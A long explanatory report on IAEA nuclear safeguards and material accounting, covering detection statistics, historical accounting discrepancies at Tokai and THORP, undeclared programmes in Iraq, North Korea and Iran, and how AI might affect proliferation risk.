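# Nuclear safeguards and material accounting as a defence against AI-assisted proliferation

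## What does a nuclear weapon require, and which controls stand in the way?

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The core measure is material accounting, in which a plant's operator measures and records all the nuclear material that enters, leaves and remains there, and inspectors compare those records with what they find. The IAEA's governing board approved the first safeguards rules in 1961, with a focus on states that had reactors and engineers and might one day want a bomb. Knowledge of how nuclear weapons work has spread since then, and AI models that answer technical questions, write software and plan long projects may spread it further. Specialists disagree about how far controls on material would still limit a state or group that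 had such help.

### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits an atomic nucleus, the split releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split further nuclei. Fissile material is material that can sustain this reaction with fast neutrons, which for weapons means in practice highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium that someone has separated from used reactor fuel. (In its safeguards glossary the IAEA keeps the word for isotopes that neutrons of any energy can split, a narrower and more technical sense.)

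Almost all soil, rock and water contains some uranium, but a uranium weapon depends on one isotope, uranium-235. Isotopes are variants of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235 and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, according to *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US science advocacy group. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and splits only when a fast one strikes it, so a fast chain reaction dies out in natural uranium. A weapon-maker must therefore first remove most of the uranium-238.

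Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them using their small difference in mass. Modern plants pass uranium gas through long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges because each machine enriches it only slightly. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor contains 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235. At 20 per cent the material counts as HEU, and weapons programmes typically go to 90 per cent or more. The Union of Concerned Scientists regards enrichment as the main barrier to obtaining weapon-usable uranium, but adds that material somewhat below 20 per cent is probably usable too, in larger amounts. It also notes that the owner of a commercial plant can reconfigure it to make HEU, so civilian enrichment plants interest inspectors even when they produce only reactor fuel.

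Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, and it stays in the spent fuel among intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing chemically separates nuclear material from that waste. The chemistry is long established, and separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element. However, the radiation makes reprocessing difficult, because workers need heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment. Producing the plutonium also requires building and running a reactor first.

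Enrichment and reprocessing both require industrial plant that is hard to hide, because it gives off detectable emissions or needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, contrast this with the final assembly of a weapon, which a state can carry out in small laboratories or at scattered sites. Governments and inspectors have long concentrated on material because making it is the hard part of a weapons programme and also the part they can detect.

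The IAEA plans inspections around the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for HEU, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA equates the last figure with about ten tonnes of natural uranium. A significant quantity includes an allowance for processing losses, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency also estimates that a state that had already built and tested everything else would need about 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into weapon components, and 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20 per cent.

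The world has a large stock of fissile material. The Union of Concerned Scientists put the global stock in 2024 at 1,250 tonnes of HEU and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. The plutonium alone comes to almost 69,000 significant quantities. But few governments and companies hold fissile material or can make it, and the controls exist to keep it that way.

### Three routes to the material

A would-be weapon maker can obtain fissile material in three ways. A state can divert declared material from peaceful use, or it can make material secretly, at undeclared sites or through undeclared activities. A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, can steal material or buy stolen material. Such a group is unlikely to be able to run its own enrichment plant or reactor, so it depends on other people's stocks.

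The main control against diversion is safeguards at declared plants. The search for undeclared activities is the main control against secret production, and the IAEA conducts this too, with wider powers where a state has granted them. Nuclear security, which protects material and plants with guards, barriers and other means, is the main control against theft and illicit sale. Export controls, the licensing rules for selling nuclear equipment and certain industrial goods across borders, can hinder both diversion and secret production, because a state that wants to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant often has to buy parts abroad. A state can also combine these two routes, as in an example in the IAEA's glossary that begins with declared spent fuel and ends at an undeclared site.

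### Who runs the controls, and where their powers stop

The legal basis for most of these controls is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Each party without nuclear weapons promises not to make or acquire them, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The treaty also recognises every party's right to civilian nuclear energy. This makes control harder because, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, the same materials and processes serve both energy and weapons. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

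Safeguards under the treaty operate on a large scale. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. That year its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Measurement error limits what accounting can reveal in plants that handle material in bulk. More fundamentally, checks on declared material cannot find material that a state never declared.

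In 1991, the discovery of Iraq's large clandestine programme revealed how much inspectors had missed. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activities. The protocol binds only the states that accept it. Of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in mid-2025, 144 had one in force.

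The IAEA also cannot force a state to admit inspectors. It can inspect and report, and its Board of Governors can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but any serious pressure after that has to come from governments. Iran is the current example. It declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States later joined. Seventeen months later, Iran had still not let inspectors in, and the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not left the NPT, though Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes its government weighing whether to stay.

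None of the nine nuclear-armed states is under full safeguards. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five parties qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, but they have made voluntary agreements of limited scope. The IAEA's conclusion about them for 2024, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, covers only "selected facilities" and allows for material that the states had withdrawn from safeguards, as their agreements permit. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the agency checks only particular facilities and items there. North Korea, the ninth state, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. The IAEA therefore has no full account of the fissile material in any of the nine, and its records would not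 show a theft from one of their military stocks.

Preventing theft is separate from safeguards, and each state is responsible for it. The IAEA has no legal authority over how a state guards its material, but it offers help when a government asks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), a report for a Vienna research centre, describes the usual measures as armed guards, fortified barriers and, more recently, protection against cyberattack. The category of material that raises most concern about theft starts at 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, unless the material is intensely radioactive, as spent fuel is. These thresholds are well below the significant quantity used in safeguards, which makes sense because a thief may come back for more or have accomplices elsewhere.

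National governments run export controls. The NPT bars its parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material involved is under safeguards. Governments also require export licences for ordinary industrial goods that have a nuclear use. Licensing stops a sale only where a government enforces it, and it does not cover what a country learns to build itself. Enrichment technology from Pakistan reached both North Korea and Iran through illicit transfers.

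### What AI is supposed to be unable to change

In assessments of AI risk, *uplift* means how much an AI system adds to what someone could do without it. A chatbot that repeats a fact the user could have found in a library adds little beyond convenience, even if the conversation looks alarming, but one that can stand in for an engineer the user could never have hired may add a lot. A *physical chokepoint* is a material or machine that a dangerous project cannot do without and that few people can supply. Fissile material is the standard example.

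Together, the two ideas imply that AI can supply knowledge but not material, so controlling material limits the risk. Case Lackner and Kara think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that a group might manage to build a crude one using public information. They conclude from this, as most specialists do, that access to material is the main bottleneck. This is only partly reassuring, because if the public literature already contains enough information, more knowledge changes little for a group that has no material, but little else would stop a group that has some.

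The limit set by fissile material also differs between groups and states. A group cannot make fissile material, so its limit depends on how well the worst-guarded store it can reach is protected. A state with uranium, engineers, money and several years can make its own. Doing so depends partly on knowledge, which AI might make easier to acquire, and controls can at most slow the work and give other governments time to notice.

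The claim faces two main objections. Allison and Herzog argue that AI may replace scarce experts and help a state conceal its programme, so that making the material would no longer constrain the state or expose it as it does now. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, raises the possibility that AI will help malicious actors overcome the physical, technical and logistical barriers to acquiring the material.

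## How does material accounting show that something is missing?

Material accounting is a stock-take followed by a statistical test. A plant's operator first divides the plant into *material balance areas*, with boundaries that let staff measure everything that crosses them and everything that lies inside. Staff record each batch at fixed measurement points as it enters or leaves. At intervals, usually once a year, they also take a physical inventory, which in a plant full of pipes and tanks means cleaning out the process equipment and measuring what they find. The results go into a short equation for *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

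MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

Receipts include every increase in material, and shipments include every decrease, including measured waste and plutonium that has decayed. If a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,950 kg, its records should show 550 kg at the end. If it finds 530 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg.

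The operator supplies all of these figures, and a state could falsify them to hide a diversion. IAEA inspectors therefore compare the plant's records with the state's reports and measure a random selection of the material themselves, on the spot with portable instruments or by sending samples to the agency's laboratories in Austria. They can then recalculate MUF with their own measurements in place of the operator's.

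A gap of twenty kilograms of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities, would be an emergency at some plants but unremarkable over a year at others.

### Counting items and measuring bulk

Most reactors and fuel stores hold their material as sealed, numbered objects such as fuel assemblies. MUF at these *item facilities* should be exactly zero. If it is not, someone has made a clerical mistake or an object is missing, and staff can check for both. Inspectors count the assemblies, read their identification numbers and test some of them for radiation. For example, spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow, so inspectors can tell it from a dummy using a viewing device above the pool.

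The chance of catching a missing item depends mostly on how many items inspectors check. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of checks is n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D is the number that a diverter would have to tamper with to obtain the target amount, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, equates a significant quantity of plutonium in spent fuel with about two assemblies from a common type of power reactor. In an illustrative pool of 200 assemblies, inspectors would have to check 137 for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of two missing ones, 59 for a 50 per cent chance and 22 for a 20 per cent chance. The formula assumes that each check is reliable, in which case more inspection time always increases confidence.

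*Bulk handling facilities*, such as enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants, process loose powder, liquid or gas. Staff cannot count plutonium dissolved in acid, so they measure the volume in a tank, take a sample, and work out the concentration and the mix of isotopes. Each step adds error. Random error varies from one measurement to the next and tends to average out over many repetitions. Systematic error, such as that from a slightly miscalibrated tank gauge, stays the same throughout a series of measurements, so repeating them does not reduce it.

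Some material also stays behind in the plant, as powder stuck to the inside of equipment or metal deposited on pipe walls. Operators call this *hold-up* and estimate most of it from models because they cannot weigh it. Some of it comes out only when workers dismantle the plant. More plutonium ends up in scrap and waste, which are hard to measure accurately. A bulk plant will therefore almost never report a MUF of zero, even if nobody has taken anything, and in some years its MUF will be negative, an apparent gain.

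The expected error in closing a material balance differs greatly by type of plant. The IAEA still lists standard values that it drew up in the 1970s from operating experience. Expressed as relative standard deviations, they are 0.2 per cent for enrichment plants, 0.5 per cent for plutonium fuel factories, 1 per cent for plutonium at reprocessing plants, 4 per cent for separate scrap stores and 25 per cent for separate waste stores.

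### Setting the alarm

The standard deviation of MUF, usually written σ, is the typical size of the error in a balance when nothing is missing. Analysts calculate it by combining the measurement errors in all four terms of the equation. They then choose a threshold, and a MUF above it triggers an investigation. Lowering the threshold catches more real losses but also leads to more investigations when nothing is missing. Reducing both missed losses and false alarms requires a smaller σ.

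The IAEA's traditional inspection goal for a plant has two parts, quantity and timeliness. For quantity, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity or more between one physical inventory and the next. For timeliness, they must make enough checks during the year to conclude that nobody has removed that amount at once. Lyman gives detection deadlines of one month for separated plutonium and HEU, three months for such material in spent fuel, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The agency can extend these deadlines in states where it has concluded that there are no undeclared activities. Even the one-month deadline is longer than the one to three weeks that the IAEA estimates it would take to turn plutonium oxide into weapon components.

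The 2022 glossary lists 20, 50 and 90 per cent as the usual low, medium and high detection probabilities for planning samples, and it gives 1 per cent as a typical probability of a false alarm. The agency now sets detection targets state by state in internal documents. In the 1970s, its standing advisory group recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent, with false alarms below 5 per cent.

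An illustrative example with realistic inputs shows how far a large plant is from that benchmark. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) quotes a 2009 passage with the same inputs by Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. The plant in the example handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with 1 per cent measurement uncertainty, so σ is 80 kg. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.645σ, or 132 kg. For a 95 per cent chance that MUF exceeds the threshold, the true loss must be another 1.645σ above it. The smallest loss that the plant can reliably detect is therefore 3.29σ, or 263 kg, about 33 significant quantities.

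| False-alarm probability | Alarm threshold | Loss found 95% of the time | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing | Chance of an alarm if 80 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 103 kg | 234 kg | 12% | 39% |
| 5% | 132 kg | 263 kg | 6% | 26% |
| 1% | 186 kg | 318 kg | 1.3% | 9% |

The fourth column shows that the annual balance has a 6 per cent chance of raising an alarm when one significant quantity is missing, barely more than the 5 per cent chance when nothing is missing. The MUF of 20 kg in the first example is a quarter of one standard deviation and would attract no attention.

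### Miller's critique

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper published by the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group. According to Lyman, Miller calculated that the smallest loss an annual balance could reliably detect at Rokkasho, then still being planned, was 246 kg. He used the formula above, and his slightly lower result implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg. Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at large plutonium plants.

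The agency had in effect conceded the point. It had been using a more relaxed standard, the *accountancy verification goal*, based on what measurements at a given plant could detect rather than on the amount needed for a weapon. The agency dropped that standard from its revised inspection criteria of 1991. Lyman notes that some people thought this tightened the rules, but thinks it may equally have served to hide an embarrassing number.

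Part of the dispute is about what the goals are for. Miller treated them as a test that safeguards must pass. The IAEA says it aims to give credible rather than absolute assurance, and to deter states through the risk of early detection. On that view, a 26 per cent chance of an alarm if 80 kg is missing has some value, because even that risk may deter a government that fears exposure. The argument is reasonable for large losses but does not help with small ones, where an alarm is nearly as likely when nothing is missing.

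Lyman also suggests that the world should accept more false alarms, as travellers accepted airport screening after the attacks of September 2001. This may not achieve much at a large plant. In the table, doubling the false-alarm rate from 5 to 10 per cent raises the chance of noticing an 8 kg loss only from 6 to 12 per cent. Kuperman and colleagues add that frequent false alarms have led operators to ignore detection systems or switch them off.

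The weakness is serious but confined to a few places. Kuperman and colleagues counted five operating commercial reprocessing plants and three commercial factories making mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium. Most of the world's nuclear sites are reactors and stores, where inspectors count items. Enrichment plants handle bulk material, but with smaller relative errors. In normal operation they contain nothing that could be used directly in a weapon, so the main worry is that a state could reconfigure the plant or divert material to a hidden one.

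Measurement error at a large plutonium plant could hide a state's diversion of enough material for several weapons. It would also hide a theft by an employee, and a group that wanted one crude weapon would need only a tiny share of the plutonium passing through the plant. Lyman points out that timely warning is also less useful against theft. Governments can put pressure on a state once they learn of a diversion, but a group that has escaped with the material may be beyond their reach.

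### Closing the balance more often

The main reply to Miller's critique comes from an earlier paper, *The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants*. In it, Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley (1979) of the Los Alamos laboratory argued that conventional accounting might meet the IAEA's goals at larger plants if operators supplemented it with *near-real-time accounting*. Under this method, staff estimate the inventory while the plant is running and close a balance every few days or weeks. The IAEA had put a version into use by late 1990, according to the agency's *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*.

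The illustrative plant handles 160 kg of plutonium in each of its 50 working weeks, so a standard deviation of 1 per cent is 1.6 kg. A sudden loss of 8 kg is therefore five standard deviations in a weekly balance, compared with a tenth of one in a yearly balance. The alarm threshold has to be stricter, because 50 tests a year give 50 chances of a false alarm. But even with the false-alarm rate held at 5 per cent for the whole year, the plant could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 7.6 kg. Miller accepted this, and calculated that weekly physical inventories would allow inspectors to detect the abrupt loss of a significant quantity.

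A physical inventory at a large plant takes about a week, so for a weekly balance staff must instead measure material in process, which brings back much of the error. A rough inventory is good enough for an annual balance, because 500 kg in process is small beside a flow of 8,000 kg, but it is not good enough for a weekly one. If staff measured that 500 kg to within 1 per cent at the start and end of each week, with independent errors, the smallest sudden loss they could reliably detect would rise from 7.6 kg to about 34 kg. Sellinschegg, Ikawa and colleagues (1983), in *NEAR REAL TIME MATERIAL ACCOUNTANCY*, reported that most of the plutonium in process sits in tanks where staff can measure it, but that the plutonium in the solvent-extraction equipment, where the chemical separation happens, did not appear to be directly measurable.

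Slow losses are harder still. A loss of 8 kg spread evenly over the year comes to 0.16 kg a week, a tenth of the weekly error even with perfect inventories. Analysts can add the weekly results together, but each week's closing inventory is the next week's opening inventory, so these terms cancel and the sum is simply the annual balance again. What they can then detect depends on the kind of error:

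- If all the error in measuring the flow were random, it would partly cancel over 50 weeks. The yearly σ would be 11 kg, and the plant could reliably find a loss of 37 kg.
- If it were all systematic, every week would be wrong in the same direction. The yearly σ would be 80 kg and the detectable loss 263 kg, exactly as before.
- A mixture of 0.8 per cent random and 0.6 per cent systematic error, which also combines to 1 per cent in a single week, would give about 160 kg.

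In the mixed case, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the systematic part, although it is the smaller of the two. Sequential tests partly compensate for this by examining the order of the balances as well as their total. They raise an alarm when small discrepancies keep occurring in the same direction. This can expose a loss that begins partway through a plant's history, because the pattern changes. However, a slow drift in an instrument produces a similar pattern, so someone must then determine the cause.

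### Tokai and THORP

Two plants at Tokai in Japan accumulated large accounting discrepancies. Nobody has shown that material was diverted from either plant, and Kuperman and colleagues note that the IAEA has never accused Japan of obstructing inspectors in order to divert material.

The first was a MOX fuel factory that opened in 1988. Plutonium powder soon began to collect in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle the material. The operator, PNC, worked with Los Alamos on an instrument to measure the powder in place, but its measurements had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent. By 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg, and 15 per cent of that is more than 10 kg, which exceeds a significant quantity. Lyman reports that the IAEA could not rule out with 95 per cent confidence that a significant quantity was missing, even if all of the MUF was assumed to be hold-up. The agency asked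 PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the contents directly, but PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public. PNC then shut the factory, spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg. This was more than two years after the disclosure, compared with a detection goal of one month.

The reprocessing plant at Tokai had operated since 1977. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated content of the spent fuel it had received, a shortfall of nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium it had handled. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questions how anyone could derive such exact figures from materials that are so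 hard to measure. The remaining 59 kg is less than 1 per cent of the plant's lifetime total, so ordinary measurement error could account for it, even though it is more than seven significant quantities.

A French operator also underestimated its hold-up. When the MOX factory at Cadarache closed in 2004, Areva expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in its gloveboxes. Kuperman and colleagues report that the clean-up had recovered 22 kg by October 2009, and that France's Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg.

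Material really did leave the process at Sellafield in north-west England. THORP, the site's large reprocessing plant, dissolved spent fuel in acid and measured the solution in two accountancy tanks. In 2004 a pipe feeding one of the tanks began to leak. According to Lyman, it eventually released 83.4 cubic metres of solution containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The plutonium alone came to almost 24 significant quantities. Several safety detectors were out of order. The plant's safeguards staff found the first sign of the leak in March 2005, when they noticed an anomalous difference between the plutonium that should have arrived and the plutonium measured. The leak was eight months old by then, and confirming it took another month.

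Accounting therefore revealed the loss at THORP when the safety instruments had failed to, but far too slowly for a one-month goal. In 2001 the operator, BNFL, and inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, had described near-real-time accounting there as "fully operational". After the leak, BNFL said its accounting system was designed to give overall balances, not to track material in near real time. Euratom had access to BNFL's accounts and to process data, on which it ran its own tests, but Lyman found no sign that it noticed the loss any sooner. The accident is an imperfect stand-in for a diversion because nobody was trying to hide it, but that also makes the delay harder to excuse.

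### Seals, cameras and process data

Because accounting has these limits, inspectors also check whether anyone has touched the material since they last measured it. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent a forced opening. Some IAEA seals are simple devices with unique markings, while others run on batteries, monitor a loop of optical fibre and log every opening. Cameras cover places where material might move, and radiation detectors register spent fuel as it passes through a doorway. Together, these tools preserve *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record showing where material is and that nobody has tampered with it, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again at each visit.

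Seals and cameras work well in stores but much less well in the middle of a reprocessing plant. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a can of plutonium oxide, they can count it as a single item, and measurement error stops accumulating. Kuperman and colleagues describe seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and cameras on the fuel pool and on the route to the machinery that chops up the fuel, but point out that the pipes, valves and pumps in between are too numerous to cover. The IAEA also cautions that a broken seal or a gap in camera footage does not show that material has gone. Inspectors have to measure the material to find out, and in a bulk plant those measurements have the same uncertainty as before.

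Process monitoring fills some of this gap. Sensors track the level, density and temperature of the liquid in each tank, and software checks whether what leaves one tank arrives in the next. This can flag an unexpected transfer within hours, even if the plant's total inventory isn't known to the kilogram. Richir describes one such package from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, which the French plant at La Hague used for several years and which Sellafield was installing at THORP. The readings are less exact than laboratory analysis. Kuperman and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 6 per cent for one Rokkasho system, which estimates the plutonium in fairly pure solutions. Johnson recommended further measures for Rokkasho, many of which inspectors could carry out on random visits at short notice. These add a risk of discovery that a diverter cannot calculate from the accounts.

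### What AI could improve

Much of this work is reviewing data, which takes less labour with AI. Software can review camera footage, match thousands of transfers against each other and run sequential tests on every tank. In the Oak Ridge National Laboratory report *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) include surveillance video and data from other safeguards equipment among the labour-intensive material that AI could help analyse, though they see satellite images and document searches as more achievable early uses. At THORP, the anomaly emerged from routine accounting data, and a system that compared readings continuously might have flagged it weeks or months earlier. Faster analysis could also help inspectors dismiss false alarms, which would let them set lower thresholds without overwhelming the plant.

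Better analysis cannot supply information that the instruments never recorded. If every measurement of the incoming solution is 1 per cent too high, a more capable program will add up the same wrong numbers. It could detect the bias if a second, independent instrument measured the same material, but the new information would come from that instrument. At the illustrative plant, σ would have to fall from 80 kg to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of throughput, for a single annual balance to reveal a loss of 8 kg with the same error rates as before. Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that even 0.7 or 0.8 per cent at Rokkasho would not come close to the goal. The standard value for such plants is still 1 per cent, as it was when Miller wrote.

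Improving that number depends on physical work, such as more accurate sampling and calibration, instruments that work on contaminated scrap, and equipment that traps less powder. AI may help engineers design these things, but someone still has to install them in a radioactive plant and persuade its owner to let inspectors use them. This is easiest to arrange before construction, and the IAEA urges designers of reprocessing plants to plan for safeguards from the start. Kuperman and colleagues found that companies and governments have often been reluctant to give inspectors that kind of access because they fear losing commercial secrets.

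## How well does the system find what a state hides, and what happens when inspectors are shut out?

Material accounting covers only what a state has declared. If a state mines its own uranium and enriches it at a secret plant, none of that uranium enters the records, and the chance of an alarm at the declared plants stays at the ordinary false-alarm rate. Inspectors need other methods to find the secret plant. Accounting still makes secrecy harder, because a state that is afraid to divert its declared uranium must find another supply and hide every stage of processing.

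Before the 1990s, inspectors had few ways to find what a state was hiding. A *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, the standard type for states without nuclear weapons, covers all nuclear material in the country, declared or not. But in practice, inspectors went to agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had never done so at an undeclared site.

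### Searching for undeclared plants

The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997, widens what a state must report and where inspectors may go. The state has to describe its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised nuclear equipment and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can check these reports in person, usually at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, but they need a reason for choosing the place. A state that cannot admit them there may offer a neighbouring location or some other way of answering their question.

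A less familiar rule, *modified Code 3.1*, sets when a state must give the IAEA the design of a new plant. Under the original version, the state normally had to send it no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully build an enrichment plant for years without telling anyone. The modified version requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the modified rule.

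Environmental sampling works because enrichment and reprocessing leave traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the dust for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which weigh a few trillionths of a gram. The isotopes in a single particle show whether the uranium has been enriched, and to what level. Laboratories can also date the separation of plutonium, because reprocessing removes americium, which then builds up again as one of the plutonium isotopes decays. The technique is limited because inspectors have to get to the building or close to it, and because a particle does not show who brought it there.

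Satellite images cover places that inspectors cannot enter. They show construction, traffic and damage, but not what happens under a roof or inside a mountain. In February 2026 the IAEA could see activity at Iran's bombed enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its purpose without going there, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

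The agency has no spies, so it also relies on intelligence that governments choose to share. Inspectors have to check this intelligence, because governments have motives of their own and make mistakes. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that it had found no sign of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. The United States invaded Iraq that month, and its own long search afterwards found no revived programme either.

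Because each source is weak alone, IAEA analysts evaluate the state as a whole. They compare its declarations with inspection results, trade data, scientific papers, images and intelligence, and look for inconsistencies. They also work out how a state with that industry could obtain weapon-usable material, and plan inspections to cover those routes. If the state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the analysts find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency draws its *broader conclusion* that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Without the protocol, its conclusion covers only declared material.

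The EU told the Board in June 2026 that the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The total for 2024 was also 75. By the IAEA's count, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in 2024, and 45 of them had no Additional Protocol in force. The agency cannot draw any conclusion for some states with little or no nuclear material, because they have an outdated agreement that suspends most checks.

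The search for hidden plants is small compared with the territory it covers. In 2025 the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, Xinhua reported, an average of about 15 images per state. Analysts concentrate on the countries that worry them, but that many images only lets them examine suspected sites closely, not search a large country for unsuspected ones.

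The protocol has revealed some undeclared nuclear work. South Korea's took effect in February 2004, and that August the government admitted that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000 without telling the agency. The amount was trivial and the government was cooperating, so this was an easier test than states that were determined to hide their work.

### Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria

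Iraq had been a party to the NPT since the treaty took effect. Inspectors visited its main research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, from the early 1980s, thousands of Iraqis worked secretly on enriching uranium, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The most advanced part of the project separated isotopes with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped as inefficient. Western analysts were not looking for it. US planners knew of two nuclear sites when the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, and inspectors later identified more than twenty.

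Inspectors found the programme after about ten years, but only because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had given them powers that no safeguards agreement provides. A defector and US intelligence told them where to look. In June 1991 a team photographed the magnets leaving a military camp on lorries while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

Iraq also planned to divert declared, counted material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash project to recover HEU from safeguarded reactor fuel in the months between two inspections. The war interrupted the work, and inspectors learned of the plan only in 1995, when a senior official defected. The case shows why the interval between inspections matters even in a state with small stocks.

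The IAEA's own measurements showed that North Korea had lied about its plutonium. The country joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Within months, samples from its reprocessing plant indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. US satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. The concealment had lasted about three years, and inspectors had no right of access for nearly all of that time. The samples could not determine whether the hidden plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The IAEA requested a special inspection of the waste sites in February 1993 to find out, but North Korea refused.

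Iran had been working on centrifuges in secret since 1985 when, in August 2002, an exiled opposition group announced that the country was building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Some Western intelligence agencies probably knew part of the secret already. The original Code 3.1 did not yet oblige Iran to declare the unfinished plant at Natanz, but Iran had breached its obligations by importing uranium and testing centrifuges with it without telling the agency. Sampling helped to prove this. In 2003 inspectors found enriched uranium particles at a Tehran workshop, even though Iran had thoroughly renovated it before letting them take samples. Iran said the particles came from contaminated imported parts, and the agency later accepted that this explained most of the highly enriched ones.

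In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. Samples the IAEA took the following year from a warehouse at Turquzabad, which Israel had identified, contained uranium particles. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA assessed that Turquzabad and two other locations, Lavisan-Shian and Varamin, had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran's Permanent Mission replied in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, trace two investigations of Iran's covert work, one from 2002 to 2015 and another since 2019.

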